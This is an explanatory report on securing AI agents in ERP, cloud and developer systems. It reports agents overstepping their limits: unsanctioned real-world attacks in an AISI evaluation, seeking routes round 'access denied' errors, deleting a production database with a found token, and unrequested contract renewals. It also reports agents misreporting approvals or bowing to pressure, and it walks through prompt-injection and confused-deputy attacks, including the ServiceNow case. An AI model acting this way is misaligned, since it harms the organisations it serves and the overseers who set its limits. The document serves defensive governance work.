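# Governing AI agents in ERP systems, cloud infrastructure and developer environments: the security problem and how limits on agents are enforced

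## What do AI agents do in business, cloud and development systems, and what access do they hold?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out through software tools to reach a goal. An agent can open a calendar, create a ticket and send an email itself, whereas a model without tools can only suggest these steps for the user to carry out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

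Companies now connect AI agents to systems where their actions have lasting effects. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems record and run an organisation's finance, purchasing, stock and payroll. Cloud control planes are the interfaces engineers use to create, change and delete servers, storage, networks and permissions. Developer environments are where people write, test and release code. An agent needs credentials to act in any of these systems, and most organisations designed their credentials for people or for programs that always do the same thing.

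### One agent at work

An accounts department might use an agent to help match supplier invoices. A clerk asks the agent to check an invoice and release it for payment if it agrees with the order and the delivery. The program around the model sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools.

The model can act on the ERP system only by producing text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments (here, a tool that fetches purchase orders, and an order number). Other software executes the request with some credential. The ERP system checks that credential, not the model's reasons for the request. The purchase order is then added to the model's input as text. Next the model requests the delivery record, compares quantities and prices, and either proposes the call that releases the payment or returns the case to the clerk.

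Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the same cycle in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and note that the exchange between agent and model may repeat many times. This repetition matters for security because whatever a tool returns can change the model's next proposal, so nobody writes down the full sequence of calls in advance. What a call can do depends on the credential behind it, regardless of how good the reasoning was.

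### What a mistake costs

If the invoice agent makes a mistake, it may pay the wrong supplier or pay twice, and recovering the money depends on whoever received it. The accounts also stay wrong until someone posts a correction. The agent can make a bad payment even if it invents nothing and the record it reads is accurate. TechTarget's *ERP data becomes AI's next control problem* gives the example of a supplier that is approved in one purchasing process but restricted in another region or contract. An agent that reads only the approval may pay the supplier where the restriction applies.

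Deloitte's *Lean, composable, and agile* offers a way to contain this, though Deloitte is a consultancy with a commercial interest in ERP projects. In its plan, agents work at the edge of the ERP system through programming interfaces (APIs), starting sales-order workflows or ranking overdue customer accounts, while rigid rules stay in the core. Deloitte lists accounts payable among the processes that need rigid rules. Invoice matching is part of accounts payable, so an agent would prepare and request payments, and the core's rules would still determine whether they go out.

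In cloud systems, an agent might detect that a database is running short of memory and request a larger machine through the control plane. On many services the change restarts the database, which customers may notice as a short outage. If the agent picks the wrong size, the company either overpays or slows every application that depends on the database. Worse losses are possible because the same interface can also delete databases, and an agent whose credential covers all of them could delete the wrong one. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, welcomed a feature that could help prevent such accidents in the July 2026 release of a widely used agent protocol. According to its statement in the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the feature lets its tools ask the user before they run a query that would delete data.

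An agent that fixes bugs can do harm even when a person reviews its changes. The agent reads the bug report and the code, edits files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the shared code. A reviewer can reject the proposal, and version control keeps the old code. But by then the agent has already run commands, possibly on a machine that holds the developer's own keys. The CI/CD pipeline, the automated process that builds, tests and releases software, may also run the proposed code before anyone has read it. If the reviewer misses a defect, the pipeline can deliver it to every customer.

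### How many organisations use them

The most useful 2026 figures come from a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,719 people in 97 countries, surveyed in May and June. Of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents (had moved past experiments and pilots) in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents overall reported scaling coding agents, compared with 31% at the larger organisations. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build the software in-house with coding agents, so some of what these agents write ends up running inside the company.

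A company counts towards the 40% if at least one department has reached that stage. The shares for individual functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which summarises the survey, gives 12% of all respondents for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

These numbers are weak evidence of what agents can access, because the survey covered business functions. It counted an agent that only reads customer accounts the same as one that can release payments. The respondents were also mostly senior. Among those who use AI in their own work, roughly seven in ten were executives or senior managers, who may well not know which credentials an engineer has given a coding agent.

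### Whose credentials?

A principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and give permissions to. To control access, the system uses authentication to establish which principal is making a request and authorisation to decide what that principal may do. People usually authenticate with a password and a second proof of identity. Programs use service accounts, which belong to software rather than to a person.

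After authentication, a system often issues a token, a digital credential that lets its holder use an interface within stated limits. These limits are called the token's scope and might, for example, allow the holder only to read invoices. Usually, anyone who obtains or steals the token can use it.

Access should follow least privilege, which means giving a principal only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read orders, deliveries and invoices, and perhaps to mark an invoice as released. It does not need to change a supplier's bank details.

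An agent gets its access in one of three ways. The simplest is to use the user's login, as coding agents on developers' laptops often do. This requires no setup, but it lets the agent do whatever the user can do. A finance manager who asks an agent to match invoices may also be giving it access to payroll, and the system logs both the manager's and the agent's actions under the manager's name.

An agent that uses a shared service account is not tied to any one person. Several agents, and perhaps some older scripts, use the same account, so its permissions tend to grow to cover everything they all need. The log records the account but not which agent acted. Attackers can also steal keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect badly, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security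 agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. Administrators can then set permissions for each agent, cut off one without stopping the others, and see in the log which one acted. However, someone has to issue, register and eventually retire these identities. It can also become unclear who asked for the work, unless the system records both the agent and the person. Booth and colleagues list the link between the two among the things their project should explore.

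Which permissions to grant an agent remains an open question. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

### MCP and A2A

Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside tools and data. An MCP setup consists of a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as a coding tool. It creates the clients, and each client connects to exactly one server. Servers provide the tools, such as a set of operations on an ERP system.

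In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host application is responsible for permissions, user consent and security policy, according to the protocol's architecture page. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs, which is a sensible way to protect servers from one another. However, a company that opens its ERP system through an MCP server depends on someone else's host application to ask the user for consent.

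Authorisation is optional in Model Context Protocol. The protocol's draft authorisation specification uses OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens, for servers that work over the web and require authorisation. Each token is valid for one server, and a server must refuse tokens issued for another. If a token's scope is too narrow for a call, the server can refuse the call and name the scope it needs, and the client can then request a new token. Under the specification, the client should request the earlier scopes along with the new one, so that work in progress does not lose permissions. This works against least privilege, because a permission that the agent needed once can stay in its token for the rest of the job.

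By contrast, servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages directly with the host take their credentials from the environment, meaning whatever the surrounding session makes available. A list of an agent's tools can therefore badly understate its reachable access, which is everything the agent could do with all the credentials and tools it can obtain, whether or not anyone meant it to have them.

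The Model Context Protocol project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are running, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. In the same announcement, the monitoring company Honeycomb says agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries on its product, which is a more telling figure but covers only that product.

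Agent2Agent (A2A) instead connects agents to each other. Google created it, and the Linux Foundation (2025) launched it as an open project that June. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol through four objects. An agent card is a public file that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with a state, such as working, completed or waiting for authorisation. Agents communicate through messages, and an artifact is a task's output.

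An agent that delegates a task through A2A sees the other agent's card and the task's progress, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plans. If a purchasing agent passed a delivery question to a carrier's agent, the purchasing agent's owner would not learn from the protocol which systems the carrier's agent used, or whose credentials it used. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. However, the foundation was promoting its own project, and an organisation can support a protocol without running many agents on it.

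### Neither a script nor an employee

Companies automated invoices and database changes long before language models, and they have always given employees access to both. Treating an AI agent as either a script or an employee is a problem because it works at something like a script's speed but chooses its steps more as an employee does. Access management has mostly relied on no single user or program doing both.

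A script's steps are fixed, so an administrator can read the code, list the operations it performs and grant permission for them. After testing the script, the administrator can expect it to behave much the same way in later runs. An agent has no such list, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that identical prompts may lead to different actions.

They also describe an invented case in which an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. An ordinary patching script might have had the same excessive permissions for years, but the insider could not have exploited them this way, because the script would have contained no instruction for deleting logs and no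 way to receive one.

Organisations tolerate a good deal of excess access among employees. A clerk may be able to open far more records than the job requires, but mostly doesn't, because the clerk understands the job and could lose it. Clerks also work slowly, so one who misreads a payment rule might release only a handful of wrong invoices before a colleague notices, whereas an agent with the same misreading could process the whole backlog in that time. Agents can outpace human monitoring, as the agencies warn, so controls that depend on someone noticing in time become weaker.

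Agents also make accountability harder to establish. An organisation can question an employee whose action appears in a log and, if necessary, discipline them, but for an agent's action it still has to find out who set the goal, who granted the permissions and what text the model was working from. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of that access and approves payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent made every entry.

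Scripts and employees also pose risks. A script with a bug can wipe the wrong disk, and employees commit fraud and fall for phishing emails. Agents have one advantage over employees, because their tool calls pass through software that can record each call or refuse it before it runs, provided that someone has built the software to do so and the agent has no way around it.

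## Why is an agent with valid permissions still a security risk?

An ordinary permission check, like the ERP system's in the invoice example, depends only on the credential. If the agent's token allows a payment, it goes through regardless of who wanted it or what the agent's task was. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent could do there.

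A permission check can fail to prevent harm in four ways. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). Someone with few permissions can get the agent to use its broader permissions for them (the confused deputy). The agent can go beyond its task without being attacked. And a thief can steal the agent's credentials and use them directly.

### Four routes past the check

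Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker posing as a supplier could write instructions into an invoice without having an account on the ERP system. The agent reads the invoice with its own credential and, if it follows the instructions, proposes the tool call the attacker wanted. The agent's credential is valid, so it passes the ERP system's check.

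This works because a language model receives the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of the invoice as one sequence of text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where users try to talk a model out of its own safety rules, because developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as a risk of embarrassing answers. Stripping every instruction out of the agent's input would not help much, because a delivery note may legitimately ask the buyer to bill a different office, and an agent that ignored such requests would do its job badly.

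A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone gets to act for a person who lacks those privileges. An attacker can do this with hidden text, but an ordinary employee can also just ask. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An employee who cannot open the finance director's calendar could ask the bot what is in it. The calendar system would return the entries because the bot's account is allowed to read every calendar, and nothing would check the employee's own permissions. The insider who had a patching agent delete the firewall logs exploited the same gap.

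Agents can also act as deputies for one another. If one agent acts on whatever another sends it, an attacker who compromises the less protected agent can use both agents' permissions. Relying on old permission decisions can make this worse. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer support agent relies on decisions stored at start-up, although every request to account-management functions should require a fresh check. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component in the agent's workflow can then reach those functions.

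An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker being involved. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The supplier and amount may be permitted, so the payment goes through. But the renewal is a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to enter into contracts. An employee would have referred the renewal to a manager, and conventional software would have stopped.

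An agent with valid permissions can do harm when someone gives it a goal without stating all its limits. This happened in a cyber evaluation by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, when agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them simulated networks to attack and live internet access for downloading tools. It meant them to attack only the simulated networks, but according to OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet. In September 2026 the institute also reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs with its cyber safeguards switched off (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

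A thief who has copied an agent's token can send requests straight to the ERP system, where they pass both authentication and the permission check. The model takes no part in this exchange, so any caution the developer trained into it has no effect. Monitoring may not help at first either, because the agencies warn that tools tuned to normal behaviour can miss an impostor using a trusted identity.

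An attack can also combine these routes. Willison describes a demonstration by PromptArmor, a security company, against Google's coding tool Antigravity. Instructions hidden in a web page made the agent collect credentials and code from a developer's workspace and send them to a malicious site through its own browser. After the prompt injection ends, a thief can keep using the stolen credentials until they expire or someone revokes them.

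### Granted access and reachable access

An agent's granted access is the set of permissions someone deliberately gave it. Access reviews usually list these permissions, but the agent's reachable access can be much larger, because it also includes whatever the agent could do with credentials nobody meant it to have.

Suppose a finance team sets up an agent to prepare its monthly report. An administrator gives it two permissions, to read files in the team's shared folder and to run scripts on a reporting server. Two years earlier, a colleague connected a spreadsheet to the ERP system and left the access token for that connection in a configuration file in the same folder. The token still works and allows five operations: reading payroll, adding a supplier, changing a supplier's bank details, approving an invoice and releasing a payment. The agent can read the file and run a script that presents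 the token to the ERP system, so it can perform these five operations in addition to the two it was granted.

The same method works for larger cases. An analyst starts with the granted permissions, adds every credential they expose and whatever those credentials allow, and repeats until a round adds nothing new. If one of the five ERP operations had opened a store of passwords, the count would have kept rising. A credential adds to the count only if the agent can reach the system that accepts it. If the reporting server had no network connection to the ERP system, the agent could read the token but not use it from there, and its reach would fall back to two permissions, though the token could still leak.

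This risk exists even if nobody attacks the agent. If its own script failed with a permission error, the agent might see the token in the file as a reasonable way to finish the report. The agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, had also used a token it found in a file.

OpenAI distinguishes between what an agent can reach (its reachable surface) and the harm still possible once security controls take effect (its effective blast radius). An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a wide reachable surface. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but by then it has already read the sensitive records, which could leak through another permitted path.

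An agent's reach also depends on how capable its model is, because a strong enough model can get into systems even when nobody has left an access token exposed. In a test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra started on a simulated company network without domain credentials. Both gained administrator control of its research systems in every completed run. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the models, since AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error gave them a better starting point than intended. AISI had also instructed the models to break in, which a finance team would not do. Still, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time on the same network, so a company can expand what its agents can reach just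 by upgrading the model.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than separately. In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send the private data to them through the external channel. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

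A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is the official MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service. The server could read public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could also read private code and create pull requests that exposed that code to outsiders. Vendors have mostly fixed such flaws by blocking the ways data can leave. This is difficult because a tool that loads an image or shows the user a link can send data out in the web address. MCP also encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can fix the combination.

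Willison's warning concerns stolen data, but an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete a database is dangerous even if it cannot send anything out. An invoice agent is also dangerous if an attacker can persuade it to pay the wrong account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more of these cases. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
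- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta argues that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, it should not run autonomously. Its actions must be approved by a person or validated by some other reliable check. Deleting a record or paying a bill counts as a change of state, so property C covers damage that the trifecta leaves out.

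The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads documents that suppliers wrote (A), works in the finance system (B), and releases payments (C). Its owners could remove A by accepting invoices only from trusted senders, although an attacker might take over a trusted sender's mailbox. They could remove B by keeping the agent in a test system, but then it would be no use to the accounts department. The practical choice is to restrict C, so that the agent prepares payments and something else releases them. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might read the web first, then gain access to internal systems once its outside communication is permanently disabled.

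Meta acknowledges that its rule leaves some risks uncovered, including agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges. Even a compliant design can fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. An agent with only B and C can still renew a subscription that nobody asked it to renew, and an attacker can still steal its token. The rule also covers the confused deputy problem only partly, because dropping A means trusting some group of people, and that group could include an insider like the one who wanted the firewall logs deleted.

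Both rules also depend on an accurate list of what the agent can do. An agent set up with A and C, and officially no sensitive access, gains B as soon as it finds a working token. The list therefore has to cover everything the agent can reach, and few organisations have written that down.

### Would a better model solve the problem?

Prompt injection succeeds because models fail to separate instructions from data. For years, developers have announced defences meant to fix this, many with reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, some aimed at prompt injection and some at jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have little obvious interest in making models look weak.

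The researchers objected to how developers had tested the defences. Most evaluations replayed a fixed set of known attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence and adapts. The researchers therefore used attacks that repeatedly proposed a text, observed the defended system's response, scored the result and revised the text. They automated this loop with several search and learning methods, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. For most of the 12 defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

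| Type of defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training on known attacks | Teaches the model to resist examples | 96% for one defence that had reported 2% |
| Detectors | A separate model screens the input or output for signs of an attack | Above 90% for three products, 71% for a fourth |
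| Comparing two runs | Runs the model again without the user's request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, rising to 95% when the attacker knew the design |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different benchmarks. The attackers also had a great deal of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors had access to the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing a false invoice would not. But on a selected subset of tests, human participants working with limited feedback collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks. Willison is more critical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

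Models have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues had noted that training gives meaningful robustness only when someone keeps optimising the attacks while the model learns, so this method is more promising than most of those they broke. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model's resistance to injected instructions from third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. The AI testing company Gray Swan helped with an outside evaluation based on 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

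Both results probably overstate the model's resistance to attack somewhat. The internal tests use the same GPT-Red approach that was used to train it. Gray Swan had collected the outside attacks by April 2026, months before the release, so nobody had tailored them to Astra. Even so, the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% is large, and it covers coding and computer use as well as other tool use.

But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

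1 − (1 − p)^n

At a resistance of 99.79%, each attempt has a probability p = 0.0021 of success. An attacker then has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, an even chance in 330, and about an 88% chance in 1,000. At the earlier resistance of 96.23%, 18 attempts were enough for an even chance. The improvement means an attacker needs about 18 times as many attempts, which would deter someone who has to type each one by hand but would hardly hinder someone who can send a thousand emails automatically.

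The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, but neither assumption is quite true. A text that failed once will often fail again, and some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. The easy ones are hijacked early and the rest resist for longer, so the average success rate climbs more slowly than the formula predicts. But attackers also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. This learning made the attacks by Nasr and colleagues so effective. A defender who notices the failed attempts can stop the series early.

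Overreach has declined as well. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. With the standard instructions about when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%. The rates for unauthorised transactions were 7.4% and 4.3%, respectively. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so everyday rates should be lower, but the tests don't show how much lower, which matters to a company that lets agents make payments.

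In another test from the same card, OpenAI recorded what its models did after meeting a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. The tests mostly covered low-stakes situations and ran without the outside controls that might have stopped such attempts. Still, an agent that looks for a way round a refusal in a fifth of such cases will sometimes find one and use whatever access is within reach, such as the token in the shared folder.

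Better models help least with confused deputies and stolen credentials. The calendar bot may interpret the employee's question correctly and still have no record of whose calendars that employee is allowed to open. A thief who holds the agent's token can send requests without going through the model, so only a control outside the model can block them.

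## What can go wrong when an agent works in an ERP system?

ERP systems already have access controls that operate outside the model. Administrators can specify in great detail which records each user can open or change and which payments they can make. The same checks run when an agent makes the call. But companies designed them for individual employees, and an agent may be acting for many employees at once, or for several other agents.

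### How SAP limits a user

SAP's ERP software is a useful example because its permissions are so detailed. An administrator gives each user one or more roles, and a role bundles authorisation objects, as the consultancy Consilio explains. An authorisation object is a permission template with up to ten fields. The administrator fills in each field with single values, ranges or a setting that allows everything, and a request must match all the fields.

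One such object, F_BKPF_BUK, determines where a user can process accounting documents. It has two fields, company code and activity, according to SAP's *F_BKPF_BUK company code*. A company code represents a unit that keeps its own accounts, usually a legal entity. Each activity has a number. In SAP's documentation of a sample object, 01 is create, 02 is change and 03 is display.

Suppose a clerk posts invoices for company code 1000 and sometimes looks up documents in 2000. The administrator creates one authorisation for 1000 with activities 01 (post) and 03 (display), and another for 2000 with 03 only. If the clerk tries to post an invoice in 2000, the program finds no single authorisation containing both 2000 and 01, so it refuses. If the administrator had saved time by putting both company codes and both activities into one authorisation, the clerk could have posted in either company.

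Other objects in SAP's list cover supplier accounts, payment methods and house banks (the banks where the company keeps its own money). An administrator can therefore let someone post invoices without letting them choose the account the money comes from.

Two functions that change the same record may check different things, because the programmer of each function decides whether, where and how it checks authorisations. A clerk mostly uses the few screens the job requires, but an agent with many interfaces can try another one after a refusal and may find one with a weaker check. In about a fifth of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried another interface after a refusal.

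### Whose limits apply?

SAP's API policy affects which outside agents may connect. Once an agent is connected, SAP checks each request against the authorisations of the account that made it. If that is a service account, which SAP administrators often call a technical user, SAP does not check the authorisations of the clerk using the agent. An agent that serves clerks in twenty company codes needs an account that covers all twenty. A clerk who can only look up documents in company code 2000 could then ask the agent to post an invoice there, and SAP would accept it.

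IBsolution, another SAP consultancy, says an agent should instead work within the rights of the user who triggered it. If a regional manager may see sales figures for only one region, the agent should face the same restriction when working for that manager. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes separating what a role may do from which records it may touch, much as SAP does with activity and company code. A store manager's role might allow ticket searches, but each search would return only that store's tickets.

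Telling the agent to be careful is a poor substitute for passing on these limits. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated workflows in which one agent passes a request to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. It tested ten models in three business domains, with three runs of each combination. Restricted information reached an unauthorized requester in 70 of the 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. In the 30 personnel runs, the agents never disclosed anyone's pay, but they gave out performance ratings in 21. They seem to have decided what to share by how sensitive the information seemed rather than by who was asking.

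The researchers then changed the workflow so that the requester's permissions were passed along with the request. In 20 new runs, the agents answered the request every time and made no unauthorised disclosures. The researchers had built the simulation so that this failure could occur, and they tested the repair on only one model, so the percentages are a poor guide to real offices. The size of the drop is still good evidence for putting the limit in the software.

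An agent that inherits a user's permissions can use them for an attacker. AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, demonstrated this in November 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform where companies run IT support and other internal workflows. By default, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents have the permissions of whoever started the conversation. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello wrote instructions into a support ticket, using an account that could create tickets but not read other people's.

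When an administrator asked an agent to sort the attacker's ticket, the agent called on a second agent that could change records. The two agents used the administrator's permissions to copy a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make an ordinary user an administrator.

By default, ServiceNow put agents on the same channel into one team and let them find each other. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni recommends requiring a person to confirm any tool call that changes records or sends email, and keeping powerful agents in separate teams from those that read outside text. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

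Passing the user's permissions to the agent therefore fixes the confused deputy problem when people ask the agent directly, but someone can still misuse those permissions by putting instructions in a document the agent reads. An SAP authorisation object has fields for the company and the activity, but none for the author of the invoice that led to the request.

### Three harmless roles and one orchestrator

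Purchase-to-pay is the process from ordering goods to paying for them. Someone enters the supplier and its bank details, someone places the order, the warehouse records the delivery, the accounts department posts the invoice, and someone releases the payment. Segregation of duties means dividing a process like this so that no single party can complete it. An employee who could add suppliers and release payments could invent a supplier and pay it. Someone who could post invoices and release payments could pay for goods that nobody delivered.

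Companies therefore keep a list of permission combinations that no user should have and check each user's roles against it, partly because financial-reporting law expects such controls. IBsolution advises them to do the same for agents, so that an agent that searches a catalogue cannot also place orders. But a company can follow this advice for every agent and still have no segregation of duties.

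A company might have three agents, each with a role that grants a different permission in the ERP system. A fourth agent, the orchestrator, has no ERP role, but it divides up the work and gives the other three instructions, which they follow. The company's list of forbidden combinations bars any user or agent from holding more than one of the three permissions.

| Who the check covers | Maintain suppliers | Post invoices | Release payments | Forbidden pairs found |
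|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Invoice agent | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Payment agent | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| All agents that obey the orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The three agents have permission sets R₁, R₂ and R₃. Each set has only one member, so checking the agents separately cannot find a forbidden pair. Checking the orchestrator's own account would find nothing either, because it has no ERP role. The check needs to cover the union, R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ R₃, because the orchestrator can trigger the use of all three permissions.

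*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, describes a hypothetical invoice with hidden text that makes an assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. If the orchestrator followed such text, it could have the supplier agent change the account, the invoice agent post the invoice and the payment agent release the money. An auditor reading the ERP log would see three principals, each doing its own job, and the payment would look properly handled.

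Two clerks can also conspire, but the dishonest one has to persuade a colleague who could lose their job, while the payment agent treats an instruction from the orchestrator as ordinary work. The agent's owners could tell it to compare every payment with the order and the delivery, and to refuse any that don't match. That would be a real second check if the agent got its evidence from a source the orchestrator could not alter, and if it kept refusing when the orchestrator insisted.

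Ma and colleagues tested whether reviewer agents would give in to pressure from a coworker. The agents investigated an incident whose cause lay inside the company, while the coworker insisted that an outside vendor was to blame. The reviewers publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the coworker was an intern, and in 20.0% when the coworker was a vice-president with power over them. A smaller experiment suggested that the vice-president's power made the difference, not the title, but its 48 runs were too few to settle the question. When the evidence had to be independently checked before the report became official, the false blame disappeared in 20 further runs. An agent that takes its orders from an orchestrator may be under similar pressure, so its approval should not count as independent unless tests support it.

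Working out the union of permissions takes care, because agents can instruct other agents that instruct others in turn. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark with eight operational agents and three approval agents, treats the right to delegate to another agent as one more tool in the delegating agent's permission set. A segregation-of-duties check can treat delegation rights the same way and follow them from agent to agent, much as an analyst follows stray credentials to find what an agent can reach.

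The result depends on how complete and accurate the list of agents is. In a ServiceNow survey of security leaders, reported in ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, just over half said their teams had a full and accurate record of every agent in production. Almost a quarter had found unregistered agents running.

A strict union check would also reject any orchestrator that covers the whole of purchase-to-pay, which some companies want to build. They can keep most of that coverage by taking one permission away from the orchestrator and the agents under it. A person or a fixed rule in the ERP system could release the payments instead, provided that no agent under the orchestrator can change the rule or the records it relies on.

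Another option is to leave the roles as they are and examine the agents' proposed actions together. *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI* (2026) formulates the problem this way, separating the actions each agent may take from a joint condition that covers approval chains, segregation of duties and the order of events. The system would then refuse a payment if the orchestrator that directed it had also directed the change of bank details. Cumulative limits also need a joint check. In the simulations by Ma and colleagues, the service agents broke a shared cap on customer credits in 47 of 60 runs, even though each could stay within its own limit.

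### When the conflict spans two applications

Many companies manage suppliers in one application and payments in another. Suppose a procurement application stores suppliers' bank details and copies changes into the ERP system every night. An agent that can edit supplier profiles in the first and release payments in the second can redirect money on its own. Each application checks only its own permissions, so both checks pass even though the agent holds a forbidden combination of permissions.

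To find the conflict, someone has to establish that two accounts with different names belong to the same agent, or to agents under the same orchestrator. They also have to match permissions across the applications, because "edit supplier profile" in one has the same effect as "change supplier" in the other. IBsolution notes that in SAP landscapes that have grown over time, users and roles are often scattered across systems, with no central view of who is who. Companies with that problem cannot reliably check the combined permissions of their employees, let alone those of their agents.

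Approvals can also change meaning as they pass between applications. In one of the simulated workflows by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary left out that reservation. The customer relationship management (CRM) system then recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved.

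In 38 of 150 runs of this workflow, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval. The first error in the decision status was most often in the CRM system's status field, which leaves little room to record that the manager likes the discount but the committee hasn't met.

A payment agent that relies on an "approved" field would inherit the same error. The company would pay without a decision from the only person entitled to approve, even if every agent had the right permissions. Of the five failures the researchers tried to repair, this was the only one that still occurred in testing afterward, in 3 of 20 runs.

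### How a minor tool could lead to approved payments

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026 includes a hypothetical procurement scenario that combines several of these weaknesses. The agencies wrote it to illustrate what excessive privileges can lead to, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows well how small decisions add up.

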